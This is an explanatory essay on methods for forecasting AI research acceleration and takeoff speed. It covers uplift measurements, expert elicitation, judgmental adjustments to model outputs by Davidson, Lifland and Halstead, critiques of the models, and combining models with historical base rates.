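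Newer evidence from Anthropic suggests that subtracting 40 percentage points from every self-reported time saving would be too harsh. A fourfold gain means that tasks take 75% less time, so the subtraction would leave a 35% saving, or a gain of about 1.5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, staff surveys and interviews, and Lorica (2026) summarizes the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

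A fourfold gain in staff output and a doubling of progress could both be true, because labour is only one input to research. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, making every researcher four times as fast doubles the pace of software progress. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate uplift from the amount of code Anthropic's staff write, which by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2021–2024 level. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

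Experts can also guess too low. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was a factor just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

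The newest design avoids the difficulty of persuading people to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the gain from one model to another on a single task. Repeating the study with each new model would give forecasters a trend that doesn't depend on anyone's memory of working without AI.

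### Larger panels

A bigger panel reduces the influence of any one person, but it doesn't remove errors that the participants share. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Rose Hadshar and the institute later entered some of the tournament's forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which uses trends in compute, spending and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

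| | Epoch AI's defaults | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in spending on the largest training runs | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Annual improvement in algorithms | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.2–1.6 times |
| Model's median arrival year | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | | 16% | 3.75% |

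Spending growth accounts for more of the difference in arrival dates than any other input. The tournament closed before some of the research behind Epoch AI's defaults came out. The ranges also aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI gives 80% ranges and the forecasters give 90% ranges.

The last two rows matter more for correcting models. Even with the forecasters' own inputs, the model gave much higher probabilities than they stated directly. The experts' stated odds were about a tenth of the model's, and the superforecasters' were about 1/29. Part of the gap could reflect frictions, because the survey defined transformative AI by world economic growth above 15% in a year, which requires people to adopt the technology. But the forecasters might also have doubted the model's estimate of the compute needed, or been inconsistent. Nobody asked them how much of the gap came from each of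 these, so the gap can't be used as an estimate of friction.

The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts and superforecasters about AI. Many of its questions can be answered within a few years, so the panel is building the record that Cooke's method needs. The institute also worked with METR (2025) on a pilot that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about AI progress more than tripling in speed.

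Surveying more experts doesn't remove framing effects either. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Those asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable gave a 50% chance only by 2116. The answers are 69 years apart, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Researchers also gave later dates when asked how likely a milestone was by a given year than when asked for the year by which it would reach a given probability. An organizer who used only one wording would miss these differences and report far too narrow a range.

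### Which frictions have test questions

Cooke's method works only if the test questions draw on the same knowledge as the questions the experts are being consulted about. Such test questions are easy to write for some frictions in takeoff models, but for others there is nothing comparable to ask about.

| Friction | Possible test question |
|---|---|
| Training time | How long did a particular past training run take? |
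| Construction delays | When will a named data centre or chip factory start operating? |
| Limits on AI assistance | What will a randomized trial find? |
| Scarce compute for experiments | How much will a team slow down if its company cuts its compute for a month? |
| Government-ordered pauses | How long did past moratoriums on other technologies last? |
| Limits on research with 900 times the labour | None |
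| Scarcity of training data beyond human ability | None until AI has clearly passed human experts in some field |

The compute experiment would be inexpensive for an AI company and far more informative than another poll. Past moratoriums are a poor guide to a pause in AI, because the stakes and the politics differ. An organizer could test experts' judgment about the limits on research with 900 times the labour by asking about smaller increases, but someone who correctly predicts the effect of doubling a team may know nothing about the effect of multiplying it by hundreds. Weighting experts by their test results would make such answers seem more reliable than the evidence justifies, so equal weights and wide ranges are safer.

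### An elicitation of retraining time

Retraining is a good candidate for a careful elicitation, because forecasts of its effect range from a takeoff 20% longer to one three times as long. The organizer might recruit a dozen people who have planned large training runs at different companies, including a few hardware engineers. They would assume that AI has just taken over all AI research and that compute stays constant, and give 5th, 95th and 50th percentiles, in that order, for these quantities:

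- the length of a frontier training run, in days, on the day of full automation
- the percentage by which developers shorten runs each time the pace of research doubles
- the shortest run that would still produce a better model, however fast research becomes
- the days of testing and further training before the new model can do research

The organizer would first ask the experts at least 20 test questions about past training runs they did not work on. Half of the experts would estimate how long a run takes, and the other half would estimate how many runs fit into a year, so that the organizer can check whether the framing affects the answers. The organizer would ask all of them to leave out shortages of compute for experiments and pauses for safety reviews, which the forecaster corrects for separately.

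Suppose the combined medians are a 40-day training run whose length halves whenever the pace of research doubles, a minimum of ten days, and no further delay. Suppose also that the rest of a research cycle takes 120 days at today's pace. At eight times that pace, the rest takes 15 days and training takes ten, so the cycle takes 25 days instead of the 20 it would take without the minimum. At 32 times the pace, the cycle takes almost 14 days instead of five.

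Each expert would see this calculation with their own numbers. Someone who had casually given a ten-day minimum might realize that it rules out the very fast takeoff they expect, and revise either the minimum or the forecast. The group would then discuss its largest disagreements, such as whether developers can spread a run over more chips, before everyone gives a second estimate in private. The organizer would publish the results of both rounds, once with experts weighted equally and once with them weighted by performance, so that forecasters can see whether the weighting matters.

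## Adjusting a model's output by judgement

When forecasters have not modelled a friction with an equation or parameter, or asked a panel of experts about it, they usually allow for it by changing the model's output until it matches what they believe. For example, they might add a year to every date, or give more probability to both very short and very long takeoffs.

### Davidson's correction

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson ran his model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters and then adjusted the results by judgement. The table gives the number of years takeoff lasts, from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks in the general economy. The third column comes from a formula explained below.

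| Percentile | Simulation | Rebuilt correction | Davidson's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 15 | 20 |

Davidson put about 10% more probability on takeoffs of less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. His model assumes continuous progress, so it can't produce one. He also expected takeoff to last about 30% longer in general. Companies need time to start using AI in their own research and to find new work for people whose tasks it has taken over, and the model leaves out much of the tedious work of developing AI, such as gathering data. He didn't expect long delays in using AI for AI research or chip production, because that work doesn't involve customers and so attracts less regulation and distrust.

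These reasons translate into a simple formula. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a jump that completes takeoff within about four months, and a 90% chance that the model is right except that every takeoff lasts 1.3 times as long. If M(x) is the model's probability that takeoff lasts at most x years, then for any t longer than the jump

P(takeoff lasts at most t years) = 0.1 + 0.9 × M(t/1.3)

At the median, the left side is 0.5, so M(t/1.3) must be 0.44. Interpolating between the simulated percentiles gives about 2.5 years for the model's 44th percentile, and multiplying that by 1.3 gives an adjusted median of 3.3 years.

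The median hardly moves because the two corrections work against each other. The chance of a jump lowers it from 2.9 to 2.5 years, and the stretch raises it to 3.3. The 10th percentile depends almost entirely on the jump. At the 90th percentile the jump makes little difference, lowering the figure from 12.5 to 11.7 years before the stretch raises it to 15. The corrections therefore change the tails more than the median. Davidson's percentiles imply a 24% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, compared with 15% in the simulation, and a 20% chance of one longer than ten years, compared with 14%.

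The formula also works fairly well for a second set of forecasts, in which Davidson counted only tasks in software and hardware research. It gives 2.2, 5, 12 and 18 years at the 20th, 50th, 80th and 90th percentiles, compared with his own figures of 2, 5, 12 and 25.

In both sets, Davidson's 90th percentile is well above what his stated reasons imply. For the general economy, the formula gives a 5% chance of a takeoff longer than 20 years, and Davidson gave 10%. One possible reason, which Davidson doesn't give, is that the simulated percentiles include only runs that reach full automation by 2100. At least a tenth of the runs did not, and those probably had some of the longest takeoffs.

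The figures for the lower tail aren't quite consistent either. Stretching every takeoff by 30% cuts the model's share of takeoffs under a year from 15% to 9%. Raising that share to 25%, ten points above the original, requires a jump probability of about 17% in the formula. But Davidson put the chance of a substantial jump around human level at only about 6%, defining "substantial" as more than ten years of progress at previous rates in one go. With 6% in the formula, the chance of a takeoff under a year returns to the original 15%.

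None of this would have surprised Davidson, who wrote that his probabilities were "still massively in flux", but it makes his forecast hard for others to modify. According to the formula, a reader who doesn't believe in sudden jumps should expect a median takeoff of 3.8 years, with a 9% chance of one shorter than a year. It is unclear whether Davidson would have agreed, since some of his probability on fast takeoffs seems to have come from elsewhere.

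Davidson's correction also matters less than some of the model's inputs. His judgement about everything the model left out moved the median takeoff by about a month. Open Philanthropy published a second simulation that lowered the median amount of computation needed to train fully capable AI by a factor of about 100,000. The median takeoff fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years, and the 90th percentile fell from 12.5 to 6.1 years.

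His 30% covers only ordinary testing and gradual release. He did not adjust for an unusually large effort to slow AI down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months for fear of a catastrophe.

### Later coding, faster takeoff

The AI Futures Project's forecasters publish their model's results next to their own forecasts. Superintelligence here means AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures for Lifland in December 2025 were as follows.

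| | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year | 26% | 30% |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland predicted a later date for the Automated Coder than the model gave, mainly because the model might contain mistakes nobody had found. He had made a similar allowance with the model behind *AI 2027*, moving its median for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, from December 2028 to 2030. By December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

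The group's new model put the superhuman coder three to five years later than its old one, mainly because of changes to the modelling rather than new evidence about AI. For example, the old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI speeds up research. By the new model's standards, Lifland's earlier allowance of one to two years was in the right direction but too small.

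Lifland also thought that a shortage of training data would probably delay the milestone a little. The model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms, and he doubted that AI-generated data could always fill the gap.

For takeoff, he thought unknown mistakes would again tend to make the model too fast, but he found the reasons to expect a faster takeoff stronger. One was that the model omits the automation of hardware and the wider economy. Another was that companies with a vast supply of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments and so less compute.

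Since chip production responds slowly, most of Lifland's correction falls after the first year. His probability of a takeoff within the first year is only four points higher than the model's. Among takeoffs that last more than a year, he has 43% finishing within three years, compared with 23% in the model. His reasoning supports a larger correction after the first year, but it doesn't determine how large. Someone with the same reasons could have chosen 50% or 70% instead of 60%.

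Lifland's forecast of the wait for Automated Coder, measured from the end of 2025, is about a third longer than the model's at the median and about 60% longer at the 90th percentile. Davidson's corrections at the 80th and 90th percentiles are almost the same as Lifland's, although he was forecasting the length of takeoff rather than the wait for a milestone. The similarity may only mean that forecasters find similar round numbers reasonable.

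Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, moved Automated Coder a year later, from 2029 to 2030. He also widened the distribution on both sides, giving a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no human-level AI in 2050. He found it hard to believe that the milestone was more than five years away, given how much AI had improved in the previous five, and he had private information that also suggested an earlier date. But he suspected that a recent acceleration came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies couldn't sustain, and he felt he should err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates.

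Kokotajlo was uneasy about how much the model relied on one trend, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. He assumed that each doubling of this length would take less time than the last. Assuming a constant doubling time instead delayed Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. As with Davidson, one input choice could matter far more than the final adjustment.

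New evidence soon mattered more too. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. By August Kokotajlo mostly followed the model. He shifted his forecast for Automated Coder one month earlier because AI had been progressing at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. He also made it slightly more confident because three ways of extrapolating to the milestone gave similar dates.

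That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

### Editing individual simulations

Davidson, Lifland and Kokotajlo all changed the final distribution. In August 2026, Halstead instead changed the simulated takeoffs one by one. He was forecasting the time from Automated Coder to AI that can match the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

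Halstead thought that an unusual acceleration in chip production, which the model leaves out, would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. He therefore gave each run a maximum length of two years, five years or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a minimum length of six months, to allow for sequential steps in AI research that nobody has thought to model. Retraining had been one such step until the AI Futures Project added it to the model.

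A simulated 20-year takeoff thus becomes two, five or ten years long, or stays at 20, with a 25% chance of each. A three-month takeoff has a 25% chance of becoming six months long. Across all runs, the maximum cuts the probability of a takeoff longer than two years by a quarter, longer than five years by half, and longer than ten years by three-quarters. The minimum cuts the probability of a takeoff shorter than six months by a quarter.

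The next table applies Halstead's rules to Davidson's simulated takeoffs to compare the rules with the formula from the start of this section. The table only illustrates the arithmetic, because Davidson's model uses different milestones and already includes AI's help with chip research. A forecaster who actually made this correction would count that help twice.

| | Davidson's simulation | 10% jump, rest 1.3 times as long | Halstead's maximum and minimum |
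|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 4% | 12% | 3% |
| Under a year | 15% | 18% | 15% |
| Median | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| Over 5 years | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Over 10 years | 14% | 18% | 3% |

Halstead's rules narrow the distribution on both sides, while the formula widens it. His minimum has little effect here because few takeoffs would be that short without it. The maximum has a much larger effect, although it may still be too weak for its purpose. If a model gave a 40% chance of a takeoff longer than five years, Halstead's rule would lower it to 20%, which is too high to call "quite unlikely". The rule also produces clusters of takeoffs that last exactly two, five or ten years.

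Halstead also thought the model was too confident about Automated Coder. The model gave a 70% chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. Early test results suggested that AI already matched human experts at judging which research to pursue, and he expected companies to spend more on computing than the model assumed. Both were reasons to expect the milestone sooner. But he also thought unknown problems and the possible alignment bottleneck could delay it, and the model's probabilities felt too high to him.

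Halstead's correction has roughly the same effect as assuming a one-in-eight chance that the model is completely wrong and Automated Coder won't arrive before 2035. The correction doubles the probability that it arrives after 2035. If Automated Coder hasn't arrived by 2030, the model's probability that it arrives in the next five years is two-thirds, and Halstead's is about half.

To combine this with his takeoff forecast, Halstead reweighted the runs. Runs that reach Automated Coder before 2030 have to count for 60% of the total instead of 70%, so each gets a weight of about 0.86. Those that reach it between 2030 and 2035 keep a weight of 1, and later ones get about 2.

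Working with whole runs keeps the dates consistent with one another. If a forecaster adjusts the distributions for Automated Coder and for takeoff separately, the results don't show how often an early Automated Coder comes with a fast takeoff. But in the group's model the two tend to occur together, so giving more weight to late runs also lengthens the average takeoff. Kokotajlo had doubted this relationship in December. He thought takeoff might be extremely fast if it started late, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then. If Kokotajlo is right, Halstead's correction to the first date makes the forecast of the second worse.

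### Adjustments without data

In mid-2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal published a detailed critique of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. Much of it concerned numbers the forecasters had chosen by judgement. In one version of their model, for example, each doubling of the length of coding tasks AI could complete took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the length becomes infinite after 45 months (4.5/0.1), whatever length it starts from. When one reader cut the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for superhuman coders was still in 2026, and its median was 2035.

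The forecast therefore depended heavily on the 10%, which the forecasters had barely justified and had treated as certain. titotal also objected that they had replaced a statistical fit with their own estimate of when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Their final forecasts included a further, unexplained adjustment for geopolitics and the economy.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they would have liked more data, but that a model limited to well-measured factors would leave out some of the most important ones. They considered their model the least bad one available. They accepted several of titotal's corrections, agreed that they should have explained the RE-Bench adjustment more clearly, and paid titotal $500.

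Their defence of that adjustment is convincing. A curve fitted only to AI's scores could level off at 0.5, but the forecasters knew that reference solutions to the tasks already scored 1.0. They had no comparable reason for the 10%. Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but he found titotal's alternative less plausible.

Even a model that is very sensitive to numbers that merely feel right has advantages over a graph drawn by hand, though one commenter thought its authors might as well draw one. Other people can test the model, and titotal could show how much depended on the 10% only because the group had published its code. A model can also produce results its authors didn't expect, and Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast to 2028 largely because of this one.

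titotal's objection has less force against an adjustment to the output, as long as the forecaster publishes the results from before and after. A reader who thinks Lifland's reasons for a faster takeoff are weak can go back to 43%. It is much harder to remove a judgement from a parameter, because the reader has to find it first and then run the model again. On the other hand, an output adjustment is less constrained. A parameter at least has to be consistent with the rest of the model, but a forecaster can change 43% to anything.

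Another critic questioned whether anyone should adjust a model for omitted frictions before showing that its basic structure is right. The critic gave an example from the code of Davidson's model, which uses a single formula to set the difficulty of each level of automation. If a user makes full automation a thousand times harder than Davidson assumed but keeps the difficulty of automating 20% of tasks the same, the formula makes the first few percent of tasks easier to automate. The surge of investment that automating those tasks triggers then arrives about two and a half years earlier.

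The critic changed the code so that early tasks stayed equally hard, which lengthened takeoff in this scenario from 8.6 years to 11. That 28% increase is almost as large as Davidson's entire allowance for deployment delays, slow reallocation of workers and missing work on data. In another scenario, the same change barely affected the length of takeoff. No single percentage can correct an error like this, because its size depends on the inputs. Davidson defended his formula by arguing that if later tasks turn out to be similar in difficulty, earlier ones probably are too. But the disagreement shows that a forecaster who lengthens takeoff by 30% is also assuming that the original estimate is roughly right.

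### Calls for longer delays

Other critics accepted the structure of Davidson's model but thought progress would be slower. In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Trent Kannegieter gave five arguments for later dates. They concern when AI will automate all cognitive work, not how long takeoff will last. If a friction delays both 20% and 100% automation by five years, the length of takeoff doesn't change.

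One argument was that Davidson underestimated how much effort researchers waste when many of them work in parallel. His model raises research effort to a power, 0.7 by default, so doubling the effort increases the pace by 62%. Kannegieter argued for a lower power. At 0.1, doubling the effort increases the pace by only 7%, and the model's predicted date for full automation moves from 2040 to 2045.

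Kokotajlo replied that the same change added only two years with the model's aggressive settings and three with his own. He also pointed out that if AI makes every researcher twice as fast, the number of researchers working in parallel stays the same, so the penalty shouldn't apply. He added that secretive companies and ill-informed investors waste effort in most industries, and that Kannegieter had not shown that AI was worse. Kannegieter agreed that the argument needed a comparison with other kinds of research, but still thought that the hype around AI would attract unusually many investors who didn't understand it. Kokotajlo conceded this point but doubted that it would change the result much.

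Kannegieter also thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips, would set progress back by 20 months. He cited a forecasting site that gave a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035. If that risk is the same every year, the chance of an invasion during any three-year takeoff is about 12%. The average delay is then less than three months, but an actual invasion would lengthen a three-year takeoff by more than half. A forecaster should therefore treat an invasion as a separate scenario, because adding the average delay to every takeoff would give the wrong length whether or not an invasion happened.

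The review warned that AI-generated text was polluting the internet and that copyright lawsuits could restrict what companies train on. Davidson agreed that data problems would slow progress, but thought AI-generated data might eventually be better than random text from the internet. Kannegieter also argued that progress might stop for an unknown period because AI lacked common sense and could not reason abstractly. This seemed a reasonable concern in 2023, but later models have made the evidence for it outdated. A forecaster who had added several years for that obstacle would since have had to remove most of them.

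An independent forecaster made a much larger correction, putting the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at only 2%. In Davidson's simulation with the lower training requirements, the chance of full automation by then was 28%, even though that is a more demanding milestone. The forecaster's reasons were that the simulation left out regulation, coordinated delays and war, that the model might be wrong, and that robots were still unimpressive.

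A commenter checked whether these reasons could justify such a large reduction. The commenter argued that even if AI progressed very quickly, there was surely at least a 20% chance that no major regulation, coordinated delay or war would interfere. If the model was right in those cases, the probability had to be at least 20% of 28%, or 5.6%. The commenter added that doubts about the model should raise a figure as low as 2%, because a wrong model might also be too slow. The forecaster still thought robots would cause delays, but raised the 2% to 5% and later to 18%. Some of the original error came from a clumsy tool for drawing distributions.

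A forecaster can check any large adjustment by naming the events that would make the model too fast, estimating the probability that none of them happens, and multiplying that probability by the model's result. The product is a lower limit on the adjusted result, unless the forecaster thinks the model is too fast even when none of them happens.

### What companies have learned from adjusting sales forecasts

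Nobody can yet say from experience which adjustments improve takeoff forecasts, but companies have been adjusting statistical forecasts for decades. Software predicts next month's sales of a product, and a planner raises or lowers the figure to account for things the software leaves out, such as a promotion.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 sales forecasts with actual results at four companies. On average, planners' adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to improve it than raising it. Planners also moved forecasts in the wrong direction more often when raising them, which suggests they were too optimistic about sales.

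Size probably matters because planners make large changes when they know something specific. Small changes are often tinkering, or reactions to random ups and downs. By this standard, Lifland's increase from 43% to 60% looks better than an unexplained change of a few points, because he could name a process that the model left out. Halstead's maximum has the same justification. His reduction from 70% to 60% because the model seemed too confident is harder to defend on these grounds, although overconfidence is a common fault in models that leave things out.

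The finding about optimism is harder to apply because it isn't clear which way AI forecasters lean. Some may find a fast takeoff easy to believe because they have spent years worrying about one. Others may add time so as not to sound alarmist. A wish to err on the side of caution could also move dates in either direction. Kokotajlo took it as a reason for later dates, but for a government preparing for dangerous AI, caution would mean assuming earlier ones. Caution is a reason to prepare for an outcome, but it doesn't make that outcome more likely.

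The comparison is limited because sales planners can make thousands of adjustments and find out within weeks whether each one worked, whereas a takeoff happens once. The planners were also adjusting forecasts of ordinary sales, made by software that had plenty of data on similar months. Their record can help somewhat in judging which kinds of reasons to trust, but not in judging whether 30% is the right allowance for delays in deploying AI.

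In an experiment Goodwin published in 2000, people made fewer harmful changes to statistical forecasts when they had to request each change explicitly and give a reason. AI forecasters could easily adopt this rule. Lifland came close in December 2025, when he published a list of all the adjustments he had considered, including those he rejected. Kokotajlo's private information may have improved his forecast, but nobody else could check it, or remove its effect on the forecast once it became public and entered the model in another way.

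## Mixing model results with historical base rates

A forecaster who adjusts a model's output by judgement has to think of what the model omits. The forecaster can instead look up how similar cases turned out and combine that record with the model's result. Their outcomes reflect every friction that affected them, including those nobody would have thought to list.

### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a course on decision-making for Israeli schools. The members, including the team's curriculum expert, expected to finish in about two years. Minutes later, Kahneman asked the expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the course.

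In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a way to combine a forecast based on the details of a case with one based on the record of similar cases. Kahneman later called these the inside view and the outside view. The forecaster picks a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and finds out how they ended. The forecaster then makes an intuitive estimate for the new case and moves it towards the class average. The less reliable such estimates have been in the past, the further it should move.

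Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed this into a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster compares the original estimates for past projects with their final costs, then raises the new estimate enough to cover the overruns in a chosen share of those projects. For British railways, Flyvbjerg's 2004 figures imply that adding 40% to the budget gives an even chance of staying within it, and adding 57% gives an 80% chance.

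The British government uses a simpler version. In its 2003 *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* on optimism bias, HM Treasury tells officials to identify the type of project and start with the highest standard uplift for that type. They may then reduce the uplift for each cause of overruns they have dealt with, but only with clear evidence, preferably checked by someone independent. In one example, planners expect a specialist hospital to take 28 months to build. The standard uplift of 39% raises that to 39 months. The planners have dealt with causes that account for about 24% of the usual overrun, so the uplift falls to 30% and the estimate to 36 months.

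The Treasury's highest standard uplift for software and "leading edge" projects is 54% on duration and 200% on capital cost. Adding 54% to a one-year takeoff would extend it to about eighteen and a half months. But the 54% measures how far real projects overran their planners' estimates, and nobody has a record of takeoffs overrunning a model's forecasts. Adding it would also double count any delays that the model's parameters already reflect.

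### Two ways to combine a model with a base rate

Because no such record exists, forecasters usually treat the reference class as a separate forecast and give it some weight. Suppose a model's median takeoff duration is one year, the median for some class of past technological transitions is 20 years, and the forecaster gives the two equal weight. Both distributions are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the outcomes in each fall within a factor of 2.7 of its median.

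A linear pool averages the probabilities:

P(takeoff lasts at most t years) = w × M(t) + (1 − w) × R(t)

Here M(t) is the model's probability, R(t) is the share of the reference class that took at most t years, and w is the weight on the model. Quantile averaging instead averages the two 10th percentiles, then the two 20th percentiles, and so on. Since the durations differ so much, averaging their logarithms makes sense. Averaging the years directly would give a median of 10.5 years.

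| | Model | Reference class | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 year | 20 years | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 1 year or less | 50% | 0.1% | 25% | 7% |
| 2 to 10 years | 23% | 23% | 23% | 58% |
| Over 20 years | 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 7% |

The two methods give matching medians, but a government preparing for a takeoff within a year would face a 25% risk under one and a 7% risk under the other.

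The linear pool suits a case where one of the two accounts is right and the forecaster doesn't know which. Either AI research speeds itself up and takeoff is over quickly, or AI spreads like earlier technologies and takeoff takes decades. Quantile averaging gives a takeoff of two to ten years a 58% probability, more than twice its probability under either account. Quantile averaging would suit two forecasters who had estimated the same quantity by similar methods and made independent errors, since the truth would then probably lie between their estimates.

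The median can be a poor summary of a pooled forecast. Raising the model's weight from 50% to 70% cuts the median from 4.5 years to 1.7, but raises the chance of a takeoff within a year only from 25% to 35%. Forecasters who pool should therefore publish the probabilities of short and long takeoffs as well as the median.

The two forecasts must also have the same start and end points. Any general discount for omitted frictions should apply only to the model's half of the pool, because the reference class already includes delays. Making the model's takeoffs 30% longer lowers the pooled chance of a takeoff within a year from 25% to 20%.

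### How evidence should move the weights

In a linear pool of this kind, the weights are probabilities that each account is right, so Bayes' rule says how to update them:

new weight on model = w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

Here a is the probability of what happened under the model, and b is its probability under the reference class. Suppose takeoff has begun but hasn't finished a year later. The probability of this was 50% under the model and 99.9% under the reference class, so the weight on the model falls from 50% to 33%. It falls to 20% after two years and 6% after five.

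The forecaster also has to update the forecast within each account. If takeoff has already lasted a year, the model gives a 51% chance that it ends in the next year, and the reference class gives about 1%. With the new weights, the combined chance is 18%. Leaving the weights at 50% would give 26%.

Evidence from before takeoff is more useful because there is still time to act on it. Suppose the model gave a 60% chance that AI would double the speed of research at a leading company by a certain date, and the reference class gave 15%. If the doubling happened, the weight on the model would rise from 50% to 80%. These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. The forecaster should write them down before seeing the result, and should not update on evidence already used to set the model's parameters.

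Bayes' rule only compares the accounts it is given, so a five-year takeoff would leave the reference class with 94% of the weight even if both accounts were poor. Adding a third, very broad distribution for the possibility that both are wrong makes it less likely that a poor account ends up with most of the weight.

### A base rate for the arrival of AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (March 2021), Davidson estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, using almost no information about AI itself. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort was going into the field and that it hadn't yet produced AGI.

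The simplest estimate comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with a 50% chance of success on the first try and lowers that chance after each failure. Treating each year since 1956 as a try gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research, which Davidson considered far too high.

He therefore replaced the 50% with a first-year probability based on reference classes. If this is 1/N, then after n years without success his preferred version gives the following chance of success in the next m years:

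m / (N + n + m − 1)

If N is 300, with 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, the chance is 16/379, or 4.2%. The third column of the table shows the formula's result for each class, using his figures.

| Reference class | First-year probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5–12% | Most informative |
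| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 9%, or below 4% | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% | Least informative |

Davidson had the best data for the mathematical conjectures, which he thought resembled AGI least. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and warned that others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

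The estimate depended as much on what counted as a "try" as on the choice of reference class. Counting researchers' working years instead of calendar years raised the central estimate from 4% to 8%, and counting increases in computing power raised it to 15%, because both were growing quickly. Davidson gave an initial weight of 30% to each of the three versions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is unachievable. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

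Davidson updated these weights according to how likely the absence of AGI by 2020 was under each version. The effect is usually small. A first-year probability of 1/50 implies a 43% chance of no AGI in 64 years, and 1/300 implies 82%. If the two start with equal weight, the update lowers the weight on 1/50 from 50% to 34%. He concluded that the absence of AGI by 2020 was weak evidence against its arriving soon.

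One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, called the approach useless because there is no clear "first trial" at building AGI, and so no sensible probability that it succeeds. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection. He argued that the trials are only a convenient way to generate a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will require, and that another method would give similar answers with similar inputs. That is a good defence of the mathematics, but the answers still depend on the inputs.

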